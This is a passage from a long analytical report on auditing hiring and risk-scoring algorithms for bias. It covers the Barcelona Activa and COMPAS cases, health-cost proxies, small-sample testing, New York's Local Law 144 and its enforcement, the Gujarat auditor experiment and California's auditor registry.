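A group comparison also misses people whom similar models reject repeatedly. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21) received no recommendation. If ten positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, only about one applicant in 6,000 would fail at all ten. Some positions are much more selective than others, which makes repeated rejection more likely, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more of it than chance would produce. This sample is small, but the same pattern held for the much larger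 number of applicants who made fewer applications.

People rejected by every employer could come equally from every racial group, and each position would then have an impact ratio of 1.00. An auditor could discover that the same people were being rejected everywhere only by following them from one employer to the next, which a single employer's records do not allow.

### Barcelona's hiring pipeline

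A test that separates the jobs still combines the stages of hiring. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst chooses search terms, runs them through a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

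Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only the beginning and end of the process would have found nothing to report. The shortlisting rates were less reassuring:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
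| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps were in the better-paid and full-time jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12 of them.

An auditor cannot calculate a ratio for a group that is missing from the records. People aged 55 and over were 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the records contained none of them. Galdón-Clavell could find this absence only by comparing the records with official labour statistics. These people may never have registered, or somebody may have removed them from the data. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and the agency kept no record of when they did.

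The audit cannot show what caused the gaps. It had no data on qualifications or experience, so it could not compare equally qualified men and women or separate the effect of the platform from that of the analysts' choices. The tests may also overstate how certain the results are, because one candidate can appear in many pairings and the outcomes of those pairings are unlikely to be independent.

The reassuring hiring figure may rest on incomplete data, because Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect results after it sent employers a shortlist. Even with complete data, equal hiring after unequal shortlisting would need an explanation. Employers might have preferred women, or analysts might have shortlisted only women who were stronger candidates than the men on the list.

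Small gaps at each stage can also compound. If a group's ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the group's ratio over the whole process is 0.9³, or 0.73.

The result of a bias test also depends on when it is run. Between 2017 and 2022, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. The overall shortlisting rate roughly halved over the same period, which alone would have cut the gap to just over 3 points. The rest of the fall suggests that women's relative chances improved, but an auditor would need more information to say why.

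### COMPAS and the two meanings of "equally accurate"

Auditors who compare errors instead of selection rates face a conflict that better data cannot resolve. The conflict became widely known in 2016, when ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending.

ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk were arrested again.

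ProPublica was comparing false positive rates (FPR), the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the score flagged. Northpointe was comparing positive predictive values (PPV), the share of flags that proved right. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the two are connected. If *p* is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, then:

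FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders whom the score flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Other people whom the score flags | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flags that prove right | 70% | 70% |
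| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

The score has the same PPV for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but its false positive rates are very different. This can happen without any flaw in the score's design. The first group contains more reoffenders to flag, so at the same PPV it also gets more wrong flags, spread over fewer people who don't reoffend. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 13% while keeping 70% of flags correct, the score would have to miss 70% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score produces no false positives.

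Different base rates could explain much of the gap ProPublica found. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) gives reoffending rates of 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for the comparison group in a filtered version of the same data. If both groups had a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, the formula would give false positive rates of 44% and 26%, close to the real 45% and 23%.

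That does not show that COMPAS is fair. A Black defendant who would not have reoffended was still almost twice as likely as a white one to get a bad rating, and explaining the arithmetic does not help that person. A judge might care most that a flag means the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant might care most about the risk of being wrongly flagged. Choosing between these priorities is a moral or legal decision that depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. A wrong flag that leads to an offer of drug treatment does less harm than one that keeps someone in jail.

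The same formula helps explain the benefits office's figures. The model's flags are right 40% of the time for both groups, but its rate of wrongful flags is 5% for native-born claimants and 13% for foreign-born claimants. Part of this gap arises because about 5% of native-born and 10% of foreign-born claimants filed incorrect claims. The model also catches about 80% of the incorrect claims from foreign-born people and only 60% of those from native-born people. If it caught 60% in both groups and its flags were still right 40% of the time, the foreign-born rate of wrongful flags would fall to 10%. An auditor can report this breakdown, and the office could then no longer attribute the whole gap to different base rates.

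### What the score is supposed to predict

All of these error rates are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. COMPAS's critics could object that the records show arrests, not crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will appear to reoffend more often, and a score that predicts arrests well will seem to predict reoffending accurately.

The clearest example of this problem comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial score that a large American hospital used to find patients who needed extra help. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for a programme with more nursing support and appointments.

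The score predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients, so by that standard it was unbiased. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The American health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A model trained to predict costs therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

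The choice of prediction target had large consequences. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced their measure of the bias by 84%.

Testing how accurately the score predicted costs could not have revealed this. The researchers had to ask what the programme was for, and they needed medical records to measure that. An auditor of the benefits model should likewise ask whether "officers found an error" means the same as "the claim was wrong". If officers used to check foreign-born people's files more closely, the 10% base rate would partly reflect that extra scrutiny.

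### Testing one decision at a time

A group statistic also does little to help someone challenge a single rejection. Barach proposes replacing each applicant's protected attributes, and any proxies for them, with the values of the most favoured group, then rescoring the applicant. If the decision changes, the software flags it for review and lists the factors responsible.

In a test on census data, where an income above $50,000 stood in for a successful application, reviewing 5% of the decisions this way found 55% of the people whom the protected attributes had harmed. A review that chose decisions by group membership found 6% of them. These figures are less impressive than they look because Barach defines a harmed person as someone whose decision would change under the same substitution, so the method is partly being checked against itself.

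The auditor must also decide in advance which facts count as "merit" and which are stand-ins for race or sex. Barach counts the number of previous offences as merit in the COMPAS data, but a critic of the police might not. Barach found that the impact ratio stayed below 0.8 even after correcting the flagged decisions, because the supposedly neutral facts were associated with the protected groups. The method is still useful for choosing which files a person should reread, provided nobody assumes that an unflagged decision is fair.

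### From a number to a verdict

An auditor can support some statements about bias with counts alone. Others need a criterion that the data cannot supply.

| Statement | What the auditor can establish | What somebody else must choose |
|---|---|---|
| "Women were shortlisted less often for full-time jobs" | The rates, their ratio and whether chance is a likely explanation | Nothing, once the groups and stages are fixed |
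| "The gap is acceptable" | The size of the gap | The threshold, such as 0.8 |
| "The score is equally accurate for both groups" | Each error rate, for each group | Which error rate should be equal |
| "The score finds the people who need help" | How well it predicts several recorded outcomes | What counts as need |
| "The employer broke the law" | Evidence of a disadvantage | The legal test, including any justification the employer may offer |

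Where no legislature has made these choices, the auditor should publish several measures and name whoever chose the one that decides the result. An organisation misleads its readers if it calculates six measures and reports only the one it passes, even if that figure is accurate.

The table also doesn't show what causes a difference in selection rates. Rates from real cases combine the software's effect with all the other differences between the applicants. To show that the software itself treats two groups differently, the auditor needs matched inputs, as in the tests with invented applicants, or access to the software's workings.

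### Groups too small to test

The people most at risk of unfair treatment may belong to groups with few members in the data, especially when an auditor combines traits such as race, sex and age. Ferrara argues that a fixed threshold raises false alarms in small groups and can miss real disparities in large ones.

How many people a test needs depends heavily on the selection rate. Suppose the true ratio is exactly 0.8, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level:

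Selection rates of 50% and 40%: *n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384 in each group

Selection rates of 10% and 8%: *n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,207 in each group

Few employers receive 3,000 applications from a minority group for one job. A finding of "no significant difference" based on 50 such applications shows very little, so the auditor should state how large a gap the test could have missed. Ferrara calls the range in which the data are inconclusive a "no-power zone".

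A small sample can sometimes establish the direction of a gap but not its size. In Barcelona, analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in ten of 285 pairings (3.5%), compared with 11.9% for men. Galdón-Clavell used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of such a split directly instead of using an approximation that fails in small samples, and found a probability below 0.1%. But a 95% confidence interval for the non-binary shortlisting rate runs from about 1.7% to 6.4%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.54. The 285 pairings might also involve far fewer than 285 people, which would make the estimate even less certain. Galdón-Clavell sensibly describes the finding as indicative.

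For small samples, Ferrara recommends Bayesian inference, which starts with an assumption about the plausible selection rates and updates it with the data. In the earlier example of 20 applicants, 6 of 10 white and 4 of 10 Black applicants passed. If the auditor starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, there is about an 80% probability that Black applicants had the lower chance of passing. That is more informative than "not significant", but it is not proof. The auditor has to disclose the starting assumption, because a different one would give a different answer.

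Auditors can also combine evidence from many small jobs without pooling the applicants. For each job, they compare the number of group members who passed with the number who would have passed at that job's overall rate. They then add up the differences. Suppose ten jobs each attract 20 white and 20 Black applicants, and 10 of the white and 6 of the Black applicants pass in each. Each job alone gives a *z* of about −1.3, which is not significant, but all ten together give about −4.1. This method would not create a false gap from jobs C and D, where both groups had equal chances. The opposite gaps in jobs A and B would still cancel out, so the auditor should also publish the results for each job.

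When nobody has recorded which group people belong to, a common obstacle in New York's audits, software that looks for clusters of badly treated people can suggest where to investigate. If an auditor can submit invented applications, the size of the real group doesn't matter, because the auditor can write as many applications as the test requires. These applications would show how the audited system responds to a signal of group membership, but not how many real members of the group it turns away.

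## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

In most places, employers decide whether to test their hiring software for bias and whether to share the results. New York City tried to remove that choice with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it provides the best evidence so far on whether mandatory audits make employers disclose how their tools treat people and fix any problems.

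The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under the rules in DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an independent auditor must test each covered tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results. Ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The company that sells the tool has none of these duties.

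Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure. Discrimination law still applies, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's version of it. Supporters of Local Law 144 expected publicity to steer job seekers away from employers with poor results and to push employers to demand fairer software from vendors.

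### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that DCWP's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

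Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring résumés. The first gives the score half the weight in deciding whom to interview, and gives a written test and a recruiter's opinion a quarter each. It needs an audit because the score counts more than either of the other factors. The second weights all three equally and never lets the score overrule the others, so it doesn't need an audit. An applicant could get the same score at both companies but have the law's protection at only one.

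Outsiders cannot see these weights, and the employer may not know them either. A recruiter may believe that the score counts for a third of the decision, yet never interview anyone in the bottom half of the ranking.

Tools that look for potential candidates are also outside the law, because it protects only people who have applied for a specific position. Facebook's choice of who sees a job advert would not need an audit, and a search of registered job seekers like Barcelona Activa's probably wouldn't either. In 2022, one commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) page asked the agency to narrow the definition in the draft rules further by removing "data analytics" and "statistical modelling", but those terms stayed.

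### 18 audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices as part of the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
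| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Even these figures may overstate how often employers in general posted them, because the sample included employers from an earlier search for published audits. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell University students or offered many internships.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool was outside the definition, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have an audit that it keeps secret or posted where the students did not find it. Some employers also send their notices by email or mail, which the law allows.

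Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether missing documents are a violation. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used covered tools. If 20 did, 14 audits would mean that 70% had complied with the audit requirement, but if 200 did, the figure would be 7%.

The researchers also had the employers questioned by email. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore changed how that employer hired, though nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software treated applicants more fairly.

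Job seekers got little from the published documents. None of the 13 distinct reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Students who could not find an audit had often clicked through nearly 20 pages searching for one. Applicants who disliked the figures might also have no alternative to the tool, because employers have to offer human review only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Applicants who did get a human review could not compare the reviewer with the tool, because they would have no impact ratio for the reviewer.

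### A reason to keep a bad result secret

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

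Employers have a plausible motive for not publishing their audit results. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost at most $547,500 in a year. A published impact ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. An employer that expects no fine has even less reason to publish.

That calculation has changed since the study. The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, which Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, calls "a foundational civil rights protection" in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Employers in New York can still be liable for a tool's discriminatory impact, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, unless they can show that the tool is job-related and necessary,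 and that no less discriminatory practice would do.

### What the published audits measured

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

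The results were less flattering than in the earlier study, since 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from the way of counting. If an audit reported 20 ratios, and each had the earlier study's 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be:

1 − (377 ÷ 386)^20 ≈ 0.38

This assumes that the ratios are independent, which they are not, but it shows that a small share of low ratios can affect many audits. It also shows that some employers publish unflattering figures, although secrecy may still explain many missing audits.

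The figures may not describe the employer's own hiring, because the law lets several employers pool their data, even if they use the tool for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose a pool contains 25,000 men and 25,000 women, and half of each group passes. If an employer that contributed 100 men and 100 women had instead rejected all 100 women, the pooled ratio would still be above 0.99.

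Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to contain results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. Legitimate pooling of data could explain this, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from each company.

Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and DCWP sets no requirements for it. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would give every group about the same result no matter how the tool treated real people. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

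For tools that produce scores, the law's measure also doesn't match how employers use the scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. For example, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, an employer might interview only the 200 with the highest scores.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 520 (52%) | 480 (48%) | 0.92 |
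| In the top 200 | 140 (14%) | 60 (6%) | 0.43 |

The employer would publish 0.92 and comply with the law, while women were less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

Auditors calculated even the basic ratio inconsistently. The law requires dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. The choice matters because a group with a 45% selection rate has a ratio of 0.90 against a benchmark of 50%, but 0.75 against a benchmark of 60%.

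Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. If 99 of 5,000 applicants were Native American, an auditor could leave them all out. Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, sex or race was missing for some applicants. The law requires the employer to publish the number of these applicants, but the auditor leaves them out of the ratios.

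Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass a screening test, and 20 of 40 applicants of unknown sex also pass. The published ratio is 0.90. The true ratio depends on who the 40 were:

| The 40 applicants | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| 20 men and 20 women, with half of each passing | 60 of 120 | 55 of 120 | 0.92 |
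| The 20 who passed were men and the 20 who failed were women | 70 of 120 | 45 of 120 | 0.64 |
| The 20 who passed were women and the 20 who failed were men | 50 of 120 | 65 of 120 | 0.77, against men |

The last two cases are unlikely, but the published figures don't rule them out. The possible range becomes much wider when sex is unknown for more applicants. If it was unknown for 400 people and half of them passed, the ratio could be as low as 0.18. Several real audits had far more applicants with missing information than with known sex or race.

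Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each published ratio could go if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and none of them passed. Writing *s* for the group's known successful applicants, *n* for its known applicants and *x* for the people with missing data, the lowest possible selection rate is:

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*)

They then divided this by the selection rate of the most selected group. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures are the share of published ratios that could hide a violation of the four-fifths rule, not estimates of how many tools violate it.

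Auditors cannot fill the gap by estimating people's race from their names, because DCWP forbids inferred demographic data. The ban prevents some bad guesses, but it also rules out a rough check. Publishing the selection rate for applicants with missing data would be a simple improvement. In the example, that rate is 50%, close to the 47.5% for everyone else, which would show that withholding one's sex made little difference to the chance of passing. It would not reveal how many of the 40 were women.

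Some organisations still drew confident conclusions from such data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, a pattern critics would call audit washing.

It is also hard to tell from the audits whether employers corrected anything. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a follow-up in 2024, and some of the follow-ups seemed to reuse data from the same period. Employers or auditors sometimes replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Few reports gave the tool's version, so a better ratio might mean the vendor had fixed the tool, different people had applied, or the auditor had chosen different data.

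### An audit of the enforcing agency

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints. Its guide asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer broke the law by not notifying them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head told the City Council that it had received few complaints. Mayuga said that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for the law.

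In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors called the city's 311 helpline to test how it handled complaints. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, recounts that a helpline worker told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Low complaint numbers were therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

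DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it had not used the workbook or consulted the office when judging potential violations.

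The 17 are potential violations, so they don't establish that 17 companies broke the law. The comparison still reflects badly on DCWP, especially because the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, which left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train staff, track cases, consult the technology office and check whether employers renewed their audits each year. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the state auditors had found. DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said limited resources justified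 relying mainly on complaints.

That reply is weak because an agency that does not look for violations is unlikely to find evidence that they are widespread. Timko and Schmidt's company, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper and Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describe the Comptroller's findings in much the same way.

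### New leadership in 2026

DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

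For Local Law 144, this is still mostly a promise. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, offered only the original rule, the 2023 guide and recordings of meetings from that year. That same month, Cunningham and Witt still wrote about what could happen "if" DCWP carried out the recommendations. A New York City Council measure calls for a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, but a study would not require any employer to publish an audit.

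DCWP can act forcefully when a violation is easier to prove. In 2026, it announced that an employment agency would have to pay more than $2.2 million in penalties and about $980,000 in restitution for charging job seekers illegal fees. An inspector can prove an illegal fee with a receipt, but to prove that an employer needed a bias audit, the inspector has to show how much weight recruiters gave a score.

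### Bad instrument, bad drafting or bad enforcement

The law produced few published results and hardly any visible corrections, which critics can cite as evidence that audits are the wrong instrument. But it never required corrections, and so few employers published audits that New York has barely tested the effects of widespread auditing. The evidence against the law's drafting and enforcement is more direct. Employers could exclude themselves without explaining why, and DCWP missed most of the potential problems that state auditors found in the same companies' documents.

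The two failures also reinforced each other. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving DCWP no power to start its own investigations, but the state auditors concluded that it could enforce the law proactively. If the state auditors are right, DCWP could have contacted employers that had published nothing and asked which tools they used. But under the current definition, it would still have had to examine each employer's hiring process to tell whether the employer had broken the law.

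Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and would collect all audits in one public place. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit before using a tool. These changes would make violations much easier to find. Better enforcement alone would not fix the problems with the median, the pooled data and the missing applicants.

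From October 2027, Connecticut employers must tell people about hiring tools but, unlike employers in New York City, will not have to commission bias audits. Cunningham and Witt explain that courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test without forcing them to publish damaging figures, but the public may never see the results.

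To distinguish between the explanations, DCWP could choose a few hundred employers at random, including those that have published nothing. It would need a list of each employer's hiring software, records of how recruiters used the scores, and any unpublished audits.

| Finding | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Most employers score applicants but give the score too little weight to be covered | The definition is too narrow |
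| Most employers use covered tools but have no audit, or have kept one secret | Enforcement is too weak |
| Most covered employers publish sound audits, but the gaps between groups do not shrink | Audits with no pass mark are the wrong instrument |

The last finding would require hiring data from before and after the audits. Researchers could compare the same employers' jobs in New York with their jobs in other cities. If the impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in New York and from 0.75 to 0.83 elsewhere, researchers could attribute only about 0.02 of the improvement to the law. That comparison could underestimate the law's effect, because a vendor that repaired its software for New York would probably sell the repaired version everywhere. Researchers would also have to count everyone the employers hired, with or without software, since an employer that stopped using a biased tool in New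 York would otherwise disappear from the data.

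## Who should choose, pay and license the auditor?

Employers in New York City choose and pay their own bias auditors. An auditor who reports a poor impact ratio, such as 0.6, may lose the client, and a reputation for lenient reports may attract new ones. The same conflict of interest arises wherever the organization being audited hires the auditor, as happens with ISO certification and most audits of algorithms.

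Suppose an auditor earns €20,000 a year in profit from the company that sold the benefits office its model, and would normally keep that client for ten years. An unfavourable report could then cost the auditor €200,000. If the auditor softens the report, there might be a 5% chance of a scandal costing it €2 million, which is an expected loss of €100,000. The auditor would therefore lose less by softening the report, unless the chance of discovery were higher. At 20%, for example, the expected loss would be €400,000.

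The auditee can also get a lenient report from honest auditors. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of deciding a borderline question in the company's favour. If the company can sound out all five before signing a contract, the chance that at least one will give the answer it wants is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

Banning fees that depend on the audit's result would solve neither problem, because the auditor's reward is the next contract and the company chooses its auditor before it pays anyone.

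### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when auditees can no longer choose their auditor comes from factory pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid a private firm to do it.

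The old system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

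The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

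Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors in that system had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
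| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties, made most of the cuts. The regulator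 threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Back-checks are a weak threat if plants still rehire lenient auditors, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work.

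According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015, and its software now picks each plant's auditor so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. The plants pay a fixed price for the audit.

### From pollution to algorithms

A back-check works best when the question has a right answer. Back-checking an impact ratio would be easier than back-checking plant emissions in Gujarat, because a second auditor can recalculate the ratio from the same hiring records, whereas a plant's emissions may change between visits. Back-checks would work badly for a question such as whether a company has taken "reasonable" steps against bias, because a bonus for matching the back-check would reward the first auditor for guessing the second one's opinion.

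The threat of back-checks also depends on how many clients each auditor has. If a regulator back-checks 20% of audits at random, it has an 89% chance of re-examining at least one falsified report from an auditor who falsifies ten, but a 36% chance if the auditor falsifies two. A market of small specialist firms, each with few clients, would need more back-checks.

Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they all measured the same pollutants. An auditor of algorithms may need weeks to learn how a system works, so yearly reassignment would waste money. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a client's books, and longer assignments would also make sense for a complicated model.

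Auditors of algorithms would probably report more truthfully under such a system, but whether auditees would improve is less certain. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their pollution because the regulator punished extreme readings. New York's law has no pass mark, so it would put no such pressure on employers. Better auditors would also not make more employers publish. In Gujarat, about three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that.

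### California's registry

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. One, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering.

AB 1405 doesn't oblige any company to have an audit. It regulates audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with other state laws, and it does not affect audits under laws that take effect before it does. The text and its revisions, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), show that legislators changed the bill considerably:

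| | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Those that a state statute requires from an independent auditor | Any audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Auditor takes a job with the auditee | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is working on the audit |
| Auditee's former employees | No audit if the auditee employed the auditor in the past 12 months | Same period, but only for individuals who had a material role in what the audit examines |
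| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Auditor's published procedure | Detailed enough for a third party to assess | Must name the standards used and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Limits of the audit | No duty to report them | Must report gaps in evidence and access |

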